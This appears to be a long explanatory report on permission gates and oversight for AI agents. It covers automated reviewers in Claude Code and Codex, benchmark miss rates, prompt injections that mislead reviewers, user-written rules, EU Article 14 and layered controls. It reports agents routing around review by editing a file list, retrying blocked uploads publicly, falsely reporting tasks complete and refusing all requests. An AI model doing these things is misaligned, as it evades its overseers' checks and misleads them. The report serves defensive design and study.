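Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it seldom blocks actions users would allow, but it is weak evidence of good judgement because users approve nearly everything. On synthetic tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Including deletions and tampering raised the prompt injection figure to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the extra misses too minor to block. The 9.7% and Anthropic's 17% can't be used to rank the two products, because Anthropic used real cases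 and OpenAI used synthetic ones.

Codex's reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's. It reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and can run its own read-only checks, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*. It can therefore trace where a value came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

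Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one exact action for a single retry. The reviewer also checks that retry and may deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Trajectory Labs compared the two products in July 2026, in a test commissioned by Anthropic. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when Claude ran without a reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode added. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with neither sandbox nor reviewer. The test does not separate the effects of those two controls. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

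### When the request leaves the limits open

The most critical results for automated reviewers come from AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or code branches. A typical request is "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Similar jobs belong to other people or other tickets, and an answer key lists which jobs the agent may act on.

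Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran Claude Code's auto mode on these requests. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected a target outside the answer key. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

In 51 of the 115 cases, the action never reached the reviewer. For example, when the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a file, it edited the list of stored files directly. That list was in the project folder, where auto mode allows edits without review. The exemption makes sense for source code, but editing this list had the same effect as running the deletion command. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the forbidden actions and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones, of those that reached it.

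Ji and colleagues stress that these rates do not contradict Anthropic's 17%. The researchers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from everyday work. A model did the labelling, though a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the benchmark in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached a reviewer. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions, Codex's 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's 28 of 35. All three also blocked some permitted actions, and none showed a statistically significant ability to distinguish permitted from forbidden actions.

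One reason is that the reviewers often lacked the rule they were supposed to apply. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only limits that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. For instance, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files, although the request did not mention ownership. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which owner, area and component the agent could touch. They sent the same recorded actions back to the reviewers with and without that sentence:

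| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The missing sentence only partly explains the reviewers' mistakes. Anthropic's design treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and its March description lists a guessed job number as something auto mode should block. On these requests, the reviewer often treated the agent's choices as authorised without the user's confirmation.

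A sentence stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with these sentences added, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions may not be. Still, the firm's owner would gain a lot by writing "pay only invoices from suppliers in our records, and only for orders that a member of staff placed".

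Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of hiding tool results by having nine models judge the same actions with and without them. When the limits were unstated, adding tool results did not help, and the miss rate went from 58% to 62%. When the limits were stated, adding them cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The drop was largest for job cancellations, from 60% to 4%, where the command contains only a number and the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. These tests contained no injected text, so they measure how Anthropic's choice to hide tool results affects the miss rate, but not how well it protects reviewers from injection.

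### When the permission is written down

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite situation, in which the reviewer receives both the policy and the evidence. Each of its 50 scenarios keeps the action fixed and changes only who authorised it. For example, a refund is permitted while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after a manager withdraws it. A reviewer that always allows refunds, or always blocks them, gets half the cases wrong.

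One study tested eight set-ups on 80 permitted and 80 forbidden cases. Two made no mistakes: Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that reasons before answering, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy supplied by the operator. At the other extreme, Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. It screens text for harmful content, and an unauthorised refund involves no harmful text. A firm therefore cannot assume that a product sold as a safety filter will check whether an agent is authorised to take an action.

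A low number of harmful actions can also hide a broken reviewer. Jing and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to give its reasons in a fixed format. No forbidden action went through, but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones did. In most cases, the model's answer was unreadable, and the system blocked the call by default. When software forced the answer into the right format, 71 permitted actions went through, and still no forbidden ones did.

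Yang and colleagues found a similar case when they replaced Claude Code's reviewer with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. The stronger model had refused to answer every request in the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the drop does not show better judgement. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

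Adding a second automated reviewer can prevent wrong approvals, but it may also block many permitted requests. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control policies, Qwen3.5-27B made one wrong approval. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree removed that error but blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. Whether to add the second reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A firm might accept many needless questions about payments to prevent one fraud, but not about routine replies.

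Jing and colleagues tested single decisions with all the evidence supplied, and they did not test Claude Code or Codex. Still, their results suggest that a capable model can apply a clear permission well, and that much of the trouble on AmPermBench came from permissions that nobody had written down.

### A judgement that can change

An automated reviewer can make different decisions about the same action. When Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's reviewer on the same 24 forbidden actions at three points in their study, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. A blocked call may therefore pass on another attempt, and a successful test does not guarantee the same result next time.

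A reviewer may recognise that an action is unauthorised and still approve it. Codex's reviewer rates both the user's authorisation and the risk. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as low authorisation and medium risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the action was small or reversible. A policy rule that made authorisation a strict condition would have blocked all 30.

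Limits that a user states in conversation can also be lost. If the user writes "don't push", auto mode's reviewer treats that as grounds to block uploads, but it has to find the sentence in the conversation each time. Compaction can remove the sentence, which is what Summer Yue believes happened to her instruction about her inbox. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and tells users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

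Trębacz and colleagues describe using an automated reviewer as trading determinism for expressivity. The reviewer can judge messages and commands that the people who wrote the rules didn't anticipate, and it leaves people few decisions to make. But it covers only the calls that reach it, and its measured error rates are averages over test cases, which don't limit what can happen in a particular firm. OpenAI adds that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

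The firm's best use of an automated reviewer is checking outgoing mail, because the judgement depends on the text and the owner cannot read every message. The daily cap and the revocation should stay in code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and a person should also review any large bank transfer.

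## Can decisions made in advance count as human oversight?

An agent behind a spending cap, a recipient filter and an automated reviewer can work all day without anybody looking at what it does. The firm's owner might still say that the agent works under human oversight, because a person chose every limit. The argument for that view has three steps:

1. Oversight means that a person can shape what a system does.
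2. Boundaries and rules set beforehand shape what an agent does.
3. Setting them is therefore oversight, even if nobody watches the run.

Step 2 is hard to dispute for controls outside the model. If the owner lowers the daily cap from €2,000 to €1,500, the agent can pay out less from then on.

Step 1 is too generous as stated. A will shapes what the executor does with the money, but we wouldn't say that the person who wrote it oversees the executor, because a dead person can't learn what happened or respond to it. Surapani and colleagues set a fuller standard for human authority over agents, under which a person can delegate a bounded task, see what the agent did with that authority, intervene during the work, and contest the result afterwards. Rules written in advance can bound the task, but they don't provide the other three abilities.

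### The case for anticipatory oversight

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest defence of deciding in advance. It contrasts this anticipatory oversight with reactive oversight, in which a person responds to an agent's actions during the run or afterwards.

Their example is an agent that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader and handles dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each one, she would lose most of the benefit of the agent and could still miss what matters most to her. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a full calendar. Most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The pattern conflicts with her duty to her students, even though no single refusal looks wrong.

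Baum and colleagues explain this with a test from the philosophy of "meaningful human control". A system tracks a person's reason if changing that reason would change the system's behavior. Reasons can be close to an action, such as wanting to send a particular draft, or more distant, such as a commitment to supervising students. A self-driving car can respond well to every junction and pedestrian and still fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A human assistant picks up distant reasons from colleagues and conversation. People can't count on an agent to do the same, so Baum and colleagues want them to state these reasons before it starts.

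They call the resulting statement a normative agenda and divide its content into four kinds. For the firm, it might look like this:

| Part of the agenda | Example | What applies it during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Pay due invoices on time and keep suppliers informed | The agent's interpretation |
| Limits on authority | Pay out no more than €2,000 a day | Code |
| Considerations | Keeping an old customer matters more than collecting a small debt quickly | The agent's interpretation |
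| Escalation triggers | Ask before paying an unfamiliar account | Code |

The last column raises a difficulty. According to Baum and colleagues, an agenda has to preserve how reasons work, including their exceptions and how one can outweigh another. They argue that a closed list of rules fails to do this even if it produces the right behaviour in every case. But code can enforce a closed list on every run, while weighing reasons takes a model, which offers no such guarantee. The advance decisions that an owner can enforce most reliably will therefore also be the least able to account for exceptions and competing reasons.

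In Baum and colleagues' account, writing rules in advance counts as anticipatory oversight only if the person also compares the agent's record with the agenda after each stretch of work and revises the agenda. Escalation triggers bring a person back during the run. Baum and colleagues therefore do not defend step 3 in its literal form.

The software must also support this cycle by keeping records that a person can realistically read and putting revisions into effect promptly. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet these conditions in any demanding sense, citing tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that users should postpone deploying a high-risk agent if effective oversight requires advance decisions and the software cannot support them.

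### Objections and replies

Nobody can foresee every case. As with the rent the landlord waived by phone, a supplier might call the owner to cancel a small invoice, and the advance decisions would still lead the agent to pay it. The agent's behaviour tracks the reasons the owner wrote down, but not the new one.

Baum and colleagues reply that an agenda can be incomplete as long as people keep revising it. Triggers for unfamiliar or uncertain cases can catch some gaps during the run, and inspection can find others later. But after such a phone call, no trigger would fire, because the records contain nothing unusual. Inspection that evening could reveal the mistake, but the money would already be gone. The reply is much stronger for harm that builds up slowly. The research-group leader can notice the pattern of refusals after a week and correct it before the students lose a whole term.

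A related objection is that someone who has decided everything in advance cannot step in. The agent's owner can still revoke its access or stop it during a run, whereas someone who has died can no longer withdraw anything in their will. But the owner makes those decisions during the run, so anyone who answers the objection this way accepts that advance decisions are not enough.

Revocation also has to work regardless of what the agent does, so the owner needs a control such as cancelling a credential, not just a written order to stop. Something must alert the owner when revocation is needed, and Baum and colleagues assign that job to tripwires and uncertainty thresholds outside the agent.

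People may also misunderstand what they have agreed to, because software has to work out which tools a rule such as "Never delete anything" covers. Yan built a program in which a language model reads each tool's name, description and expected inputs, then assigns the tool to categories such as deleting or spending. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

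Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, which probably made these rates higher than they would be for an ordinary collection. On the other hand, the test included no tools with intentionally misleading descriptions. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda on simulated runs, which would reveal some of these misunderstandings before they matter.

### Who answers for a harm nobody foresaw

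Baum and colleagues also argue that the person who sets the agenda remains answerable for harm within their area of responsibility, even if they did nothing wrong. Being answerable means owing an explanation to the people affected, such as a student who lost supervision. An answerable person doesn't necessarily deserve blame, because the explanation may show that the decision was justified or the mistake excusable.

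The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for what they did only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. That opportunity seems to be missing if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by Maximilian Kiener, a coauthor of the paper, who distinguishes the opportunity to notice a particular harm from the earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. The owner who chose the payment rules had that earlier opportunity.

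This is a good reason not to let owners blame their agents, but it settles only who must explain the harm, not whether anyone could have prevented it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", who takes responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Baum and colleagues partly guard against this by holding the software's provider answerable when a reasonable agenda fails because the software does not carry it out. For example, an owner who never set a cap has to explain the loss, but the provider has to explain it if the owner set a cap and the gate ignored it.

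### An experiment with rules written by users

Advance rules might still give ordinary users firmer control than repeated prompts. Yan's August 2026 study tested this too, since only one of its three groups approved or refused every action. All 113 participants, recruited in the United States, supervised the same simulated day, from sorting the inbox to arranging a trip to the airport. The seven cases of overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages, and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

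Each group used a different permission system:

- **Approval of every action.** The 34 people in this group decided on all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A model had sorted the actions before the study. Eight ran without a question, and the 44 people in this group decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- **User-written rules.** The 35 people in this group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as adding the trip to the calendar, ran automatically.

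| Measure | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 96 of 238 | 142 of 308 | 133 of 199 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, with a plausible range of about 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action. They also took slightly less time, but that difference could be due to chance. It might grow over many days because people write the rules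 only once.

Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group did so because of an "allow" rule. The other 133 went ahead because a participant had chosen "ask" and then approved the prompt.

### A preference is not a commitment

Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Yan describes the result as a gap between a preference and a commitment. An "ask" rule expresses a preference for deciding case by case, whereas "allow" and "never" commit the user to an answer in advance.

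The rules on private information show the effect of this gap. Both actions in that category, reading bank transactions and reading private messages, were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work. Only 10 people chose "never", while another 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 prompts. If those 23 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 53% of all overreach instead of 40%. Their choice was still reasonable when they made it, since they did not know what the assistant would request.

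Some people approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, all participants judged eight example situations. In 56 cases, somebody in the rules group answered "never" to an example, set the category to "ask", and later received a prompt for a matching action. They approved 24 of these 56 actions. Yan cannot tell whether they had good reasons to change their minds.

The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the user's own requests required. A category such as spending money covers both a ride to the airport and an unwanted lounge pass, so neither "allow" nor "never" fits it well. More people might have committed to rules in advance if the rules had been more specific.

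It is unclear why the rules group approved so many prompts. Selection may be part of the reason, since anyone who chose "never" received no prompt to refuse. But selection cannot explain why the group blocked a smaller share of overreach overall, because that figure counts every overreach action. Approval fatigue is also an unlikely cause, since this group answered fewer prompts than the group that approved everything. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, but Yan did not test this.

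The study is small. Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was smaller than the others. Only 16 of its 35 members came from the random assignment. With just those 16, the gap to approving every action was 25 points, with a wide range of about 10 to 40 points around that estimate, so the later recruits did not create the result.

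The participants also had no money or private data at stake, and the study measured overreach against what the user had requested, not what the user would welcome. All 31 people in the rules group who received a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, which many would call good service. But the group also had the highest approval rate for each of the other six actions. For the lounge pass, the rate was 61%, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve every action.

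People in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them. This fits a risk that Baum and colleagues acknowledge in their own proposal, that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, which they call "oversight theatre", without changing what the agent does. An owner's confidence in a set of rules is therefore poor evidence that the rules work.

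Yan suggests showing users examples of the prompts an "ask" rule would produce before they choose it. The software could also propose narrower rules based on users' repeated answers, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones.

The firm's €500 threshold has the same weakness as the participants' "ask" rules, because it determines when the owner will decide but not what the decision will be. The owner could settle part of that decision in advance, for example with a policy rule that blocks any payment to a changed account number until somebody has phoned the supplier. The rule would apply even when the owner is busy.

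### What Article 14 requires

EU law has its own answer for the systems that it classes as high-risk, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

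- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it operates
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure

Decisions made in advance can provide part of this oversight. The article allows measures that the provider builds into the system before selling it and measures that the provider specifies for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that accompany the law, mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and also calls for the system to respond to its human operator (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Monitoring and intervening require a person during use, so setting rules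 that nobody follows up would be hard to reconcile with the article.

Baum and colleagues argue that their full cycle is compatible with human oversight because readable records help people monitor the system, and escalation triggers and a stop mechanism let them intervene. Nannini and colleagues put more weight on evidence that oversight took place. They argue that a provider needs records of the decisions people made while the system was in use, because a design that allows oversight does not prove that anybody exercised it. They also want limits enforced outside the model, since training may have taught it to evade oversight even when its instructions forbid this.

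The two papers come closest to a practical disagreement over irreversible actions. An evening inspection may be enough for a draft, but not for a message or payment that has already gone out. Nannini and colleagues conclude that later review is insufficient if the risk assessment finds that an action's irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider then needs real-time measures, such as confirmation before high-impact actions, a way to undo them where possible, and limits the deployer can adjust.

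Article 14 explicitly requires separate human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, not for every irreversible action. Two competent people must verify a match before the deployer acts on it, though there are exceptions, for example in law enforcement and border control. For other high-risk systems, as Nannini and colleagues read the law, whether prior approval is needed depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards.

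None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems classed as high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April, before the postponement, so their statements that the requirements already bind providers are out of date.

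The firm's agent would probably fall outside Article 14 even then. Nannini and colleagues say that an agent that processes invoices mainly triggers data-protection law, and they treat it as high-risk only if it assesses people's creditworthiness. But the owner could make the agent high-risk with a single instruction to also rank the job applications that arrive in the office mailbox.

The Singapore consensus report, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes a similar middle course by recommending human decisions at selected points of a long task. Those points are chosen in advance, but a person still has to judge the case when the agent reaches one. The report lists the ability to interrupt an agent as a separate principle from human oversight, so even well-chosen decision points do not remove the need for a working way to stop the agent.

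While an action waits for a person at such a point, other work can continue. Nannini and colleagues propose that the software trace which later steps depend on that action and hold back only those. If the firm's agent needs consent for a €1,300 payment, it can keep answering other suppliers, but it should not tell the landlord that the rent is on its way. Once the owner has decided, the software should check the dependent steps again before they run, because circumstances may have changed.

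## Dividing the work among the four places

The firm's owner can use controls in all four places at once, and has to decide which should deal with which harm. The table compares the options, with automated reviewers in a separate row.

| Control | Coverage | Determinism | Guarantee | Human attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment control | Complete for harms that need access the agent lacks, none for misuse of access it has | Yes, because fixed settings decide | Holds on every run if the boundary has no flaw and no way round it | Low, mostly at set-up |
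| Policy rule | Calls that pass through the engine and break a condition on arguments or records | Yes, because code applies the rule to recorded state | Holds on every run for safety properties such as a cap, but only as written | Work to write and test the rules, then a prompt only where a rule escalates |
| Specification | Potentially every step, since the agent reads it throughout, but an injection or a lost instruction can defeat it | No, because a model interprets it | None, unless code checks the result | Moderate, mostly before the task |
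| Review by a person | Any harm the person can recognise in the calls they see, including harms that no record reveals | No, because attention varies | None | Highest, with one decision per prompt |
| Automated review | Calls that reach the reviewer and look harmful from what it receives | No, because the verdict on one action can change | At best a bound on average risk, if future calls resemble the test sample | Low, limited to blocked calls that need an answer |

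Environment controls and policy rules can be enforced on every run, but they can't judge what a message means. That judgment requires a person or a model, and both make mistakes. An agent that sends mail and pays invoices therefore needs both types of control, and its owner has to know how they work together.

### When a second control adds protection

If two controls made errors independently, their miss rates would multiply, so two gates that each miss 10% of harmful calls would together miss 1%.

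Anthropic's tester study provides a check on this for a person and an automated reviewer, because both judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of them and people blocked 143, including six that auto mode allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
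| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

So adding the person to auto mode would have cut the misses from 116 to 110, or from 11.0% to 10.4%. If their errors had been independent, about 100 commands would have passed both (116 × 910 / 1,053), and the person would have caught 16 of auto mode's misses instead of six. People refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, probably because some commands look less dangerous to both people and auto mode.

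Even if the errors were independent, a person who misses 86% of dangerous commands would add little, and the testers would have had to keep answering every prompt to catch those six. The result might differ for a reviewer who knows something the model doesn't, like the owner who heard by phone that the rent was waived.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the same kind of overlap between policy rules and model judges. The rules were 174 text patterns, and the test set contained 560 actions that a gate should block.

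| Pair | Missed by both, if errors were independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and one model judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Judges from different vendors overlapped about as much as judges from the same one. A control's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the judges had already caught almost all of the additional actions it caught, and it stopped none that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions, but for each group of three judges, it stopped two or three that the group had missed.

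The multiplication for rules and judges is not guaranteed to hold, however. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in cloud administration, which they were not written for. On a set of shell commands from another team, the errors of rules and judges overlapped much more. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the gates. Yang concludes only that the main data showed no detectable link between the two kinds of error.

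A network limit fails for different reasons, because it checks where data is going, not how reasonable the upload looks. It could have stopped the upload in Anthropic's phishing exercise, but it failed in the Cowork leak because the destination was permitted. A reviewer and a network limit can still both fail when the user seems to want the upload and it goes to a permitted service, and an attacker who knows about both controls will look for that case.

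For payments, the most important choice is which records the checks use. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, had twelve small model reviewers judge invented payments. Each read one of three sources: the invoice email, the company's supplier record or the supplier's web portal. Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved came through one of these sources and misled only the reviewers that read it. Having three models check the same invoice is therefore little better than having one check it.

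Zanolini then compared two ways of combining the verdicts. A rule that required approvals from readers of at least two different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no safer. But one planted note caused so many models to refuse a correct payment that the remaining approvals all came from readers of a single source, so the two-source rule blocked it. Adding a program that compares the payment with the supplier record, and that notes cannot influence, solved this problem for all the attacks in the study.

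### How one control changes another

A control also changes how much work the others have to do. A sandbox makes many permission prompts unnecessary, and Anthropic offers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended. For Codex, OpenAI advises users who get too many routine approval requests to fix the sandbox's boundary first, "instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy escalations forever".

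Human review depends on the environment in another way. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that merges code after a person approves. The merge credential has to sit behind the component that checks the approval, or the agent can call the merge service directly. *I-HITL* (2026) finds that most approval gates let the agent reach whatever the person uses to approve, which can have severe consequences if an injection takes over the agent. It argues that telling users to keep agents away from their email is unlikely to work, and recommends that vendors build approval channels that agents cannot reach.

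Unlike a tight sandbox, a broad allow rule removes prompts without restricting access. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* points out that with a standing approval, a person exercises judgement only when granting it. That can be reasonable for one specific command. A wildcard approval for a whole type of action removes that judgement entirely, and AWS advises never issuing one.

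Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. The failed upload turned a harmless task into a possible leak without any attacker involved, so a firm that restricts one route should check what the agent tries when that route fails.

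Telling the agent why it was refused helps somewhat. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents that were denied without a reason often repeated the same call. When the gate gave the reason, blocked calls across all models fell from 983 to 719, but agents went on to meet the missing requirement for only 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. The firm can safely explain a rule like the daily cap, because rewording a request doesn't change the size of the payment. Explaining a model reviewer's refusal is riskier, because the agent could learn which wording to change. In most sessions, Claude Code returns only the name of the rule that the reviewer applied.

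### The order of checks in Claude Code

When several controls apply to one call, their order determines which of them gets to decide. According to Anthropic's documentation, a call in auto mode passes through these checks:

1. Hooks, which are the user's own programs, run first. A hook can deny the call. If it approves, the deny and ask rules still apply.
2. Claude Code then applies the user's permission rules, in the order deny, ask, allow. A narrow ban therefore overrides a broad permission, and an "ask" rule still produces a prompt.
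3. Some calls need a further check even if an allow rule matches. Changes to protected files, such as the agent's own settings, go to the automated reviewer. Commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, go to the user.
4. Auto mode's usual sorting follows: code allows reading and ordinary project edits, and the automated reviewer judges nearly everything else.
5. If the user has switched on the sandbox, the operating system limits what an approved command can reach while it runs.

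If the user doesn't answer the prompt about deleting a critical folder within two minutes, Claude Code denies the command and the agent carries on with other work. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further commands of this kind immediately. AWS also recommends denying any approval request that times out, because without a default an absent reviewer either stalls the agent or tempts somebody to remove the approval step.

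The order applies to calls that Claude Code can see separately. In Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls, and the reviewer judges the program once, before it runs. Deny and ask rules still apply to the program's calls, but Anthropic warns that shell commands can be written in ways the rules do not match.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review in Codex skips whatever the sandbox already allows. A user who adds a folder to the sandbox's writable list therefore also exempts the agent's changes to that folder from review.

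### A trading agent with and without human approval

Few people have run the same agent under two arrangements of controls. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has traded simulated money at live market prices since August 2026. Each night the agent reviews its day and may propose changes to its own trading rules.

Code checks every proposal. The strategy file must be unchanged since the agent read it, the version number must increase, and the change may not affect who approves orders or whether the strategy is active. The agent can therefore tighten a limit but cannot give itself more authority. For two and a half weeks, Zhang also had to approve each proposal. For the next five weeks, proposals from the nightly review took effect as soon as they passed the code's checks, while changes that Zhang discussed with the agent in chat still needed approval.

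| Source and period | Checked by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, 11–27 August | Code, then Zhang | 4 approved, 2 vetoed |
| Nightly review, 27 August to 2 October | Code only | All 56 applied |
| Chat, same five weeks | Code, then Zhang | 53 approved, 1 rejected, 3 replaced by newer drafts |

Both vetoed proposals had passed every automatic gate. Prices had risen above the levels at which the agent planned to buy, so it proposed buying closer to the current price. Zhang believed that chip makers' shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to fall. That belief was not in the agent's files, so no gate could have applied it. The paper does not report the account's returns, so it is unknown whether the belief was correct.

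During the five weeks without approval, the agent added 19 rules, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, typically after eight days. Four of the 11 were the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies in one night, so the removals reflect fewer than 11 separate judgements. Zhang may also have removed some rules for reasons other than their being wrong. Zhang describes the pattern as oversight moving to a later time. That works for a rule that has not yet triggered anything, but removing a rule does not reverse trades already made under it. Waiting for approval also had a drawback, because the median decision took 8.8 hours and one took more than three days.

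The most serious failures passed all the gates. Four strategies were marked as drafts, which left their stop-loss orders (automatic sales meant to limit a loss) inactive for days, while every screen showed them as normal. Zhang found this by hand and added a "not monitored" label. The agent's own review found that a limit on position size never restricted anything, because it used percentages where the rest of the file used decimals. The firm's payment rules could fail in either way, and a broken rule would look the same as a working one that has had nothing to block. A harmless test payment above the cap, sent once a week with the bank connection disabled, would show whether the rule works.

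AllPath shows that a person can stop things that well-built gates let through. It cannot establish which arrangement is safer, because it is a single system operated by the paper's lead author and the market changed between the two periods.

### Three principles for placing controls

Anthropic recommends limiting what the agent can reach before trying to influence what it does. The boundary still applies when models and people miss a harmful action. Containment cannot separate good from bad uses of access that the task needs, such as the firm's mail and payments. It should still come first, because removing unneeded access takes little effort and needs no further decisions.

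**Routing by reversibility and stakes.** AWS suggests letting agents read freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It also insists that code should set the risk level rather than a model, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead the model. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Categories that are too coarse block safe actions, while overly fine ones are hard to maintain. Many actions are only partly reversible, so *POLAR* (2026) scores reversibility by degree. For example, a wrong delivery date in an email is much easier to correct than a disclosed salary.

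The main difficulty is that risk can come from a combination of actions. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives tools a penalty of 0, 1 or 4 for low, medium or high risk and adds up the penalties across a plan, but acknowledges that a tool which is harmless alone may be dangerous together with another. For example, reading the payroll folder changes nothing and replying to a supplier is routine, but a reply sent after reading the folder can leak a salary. Hossain and colleagues' invoice example illustrates the same problem. Routing therefore needs a record of what the agent has already read, or a reviewer that reads the outgoing text.

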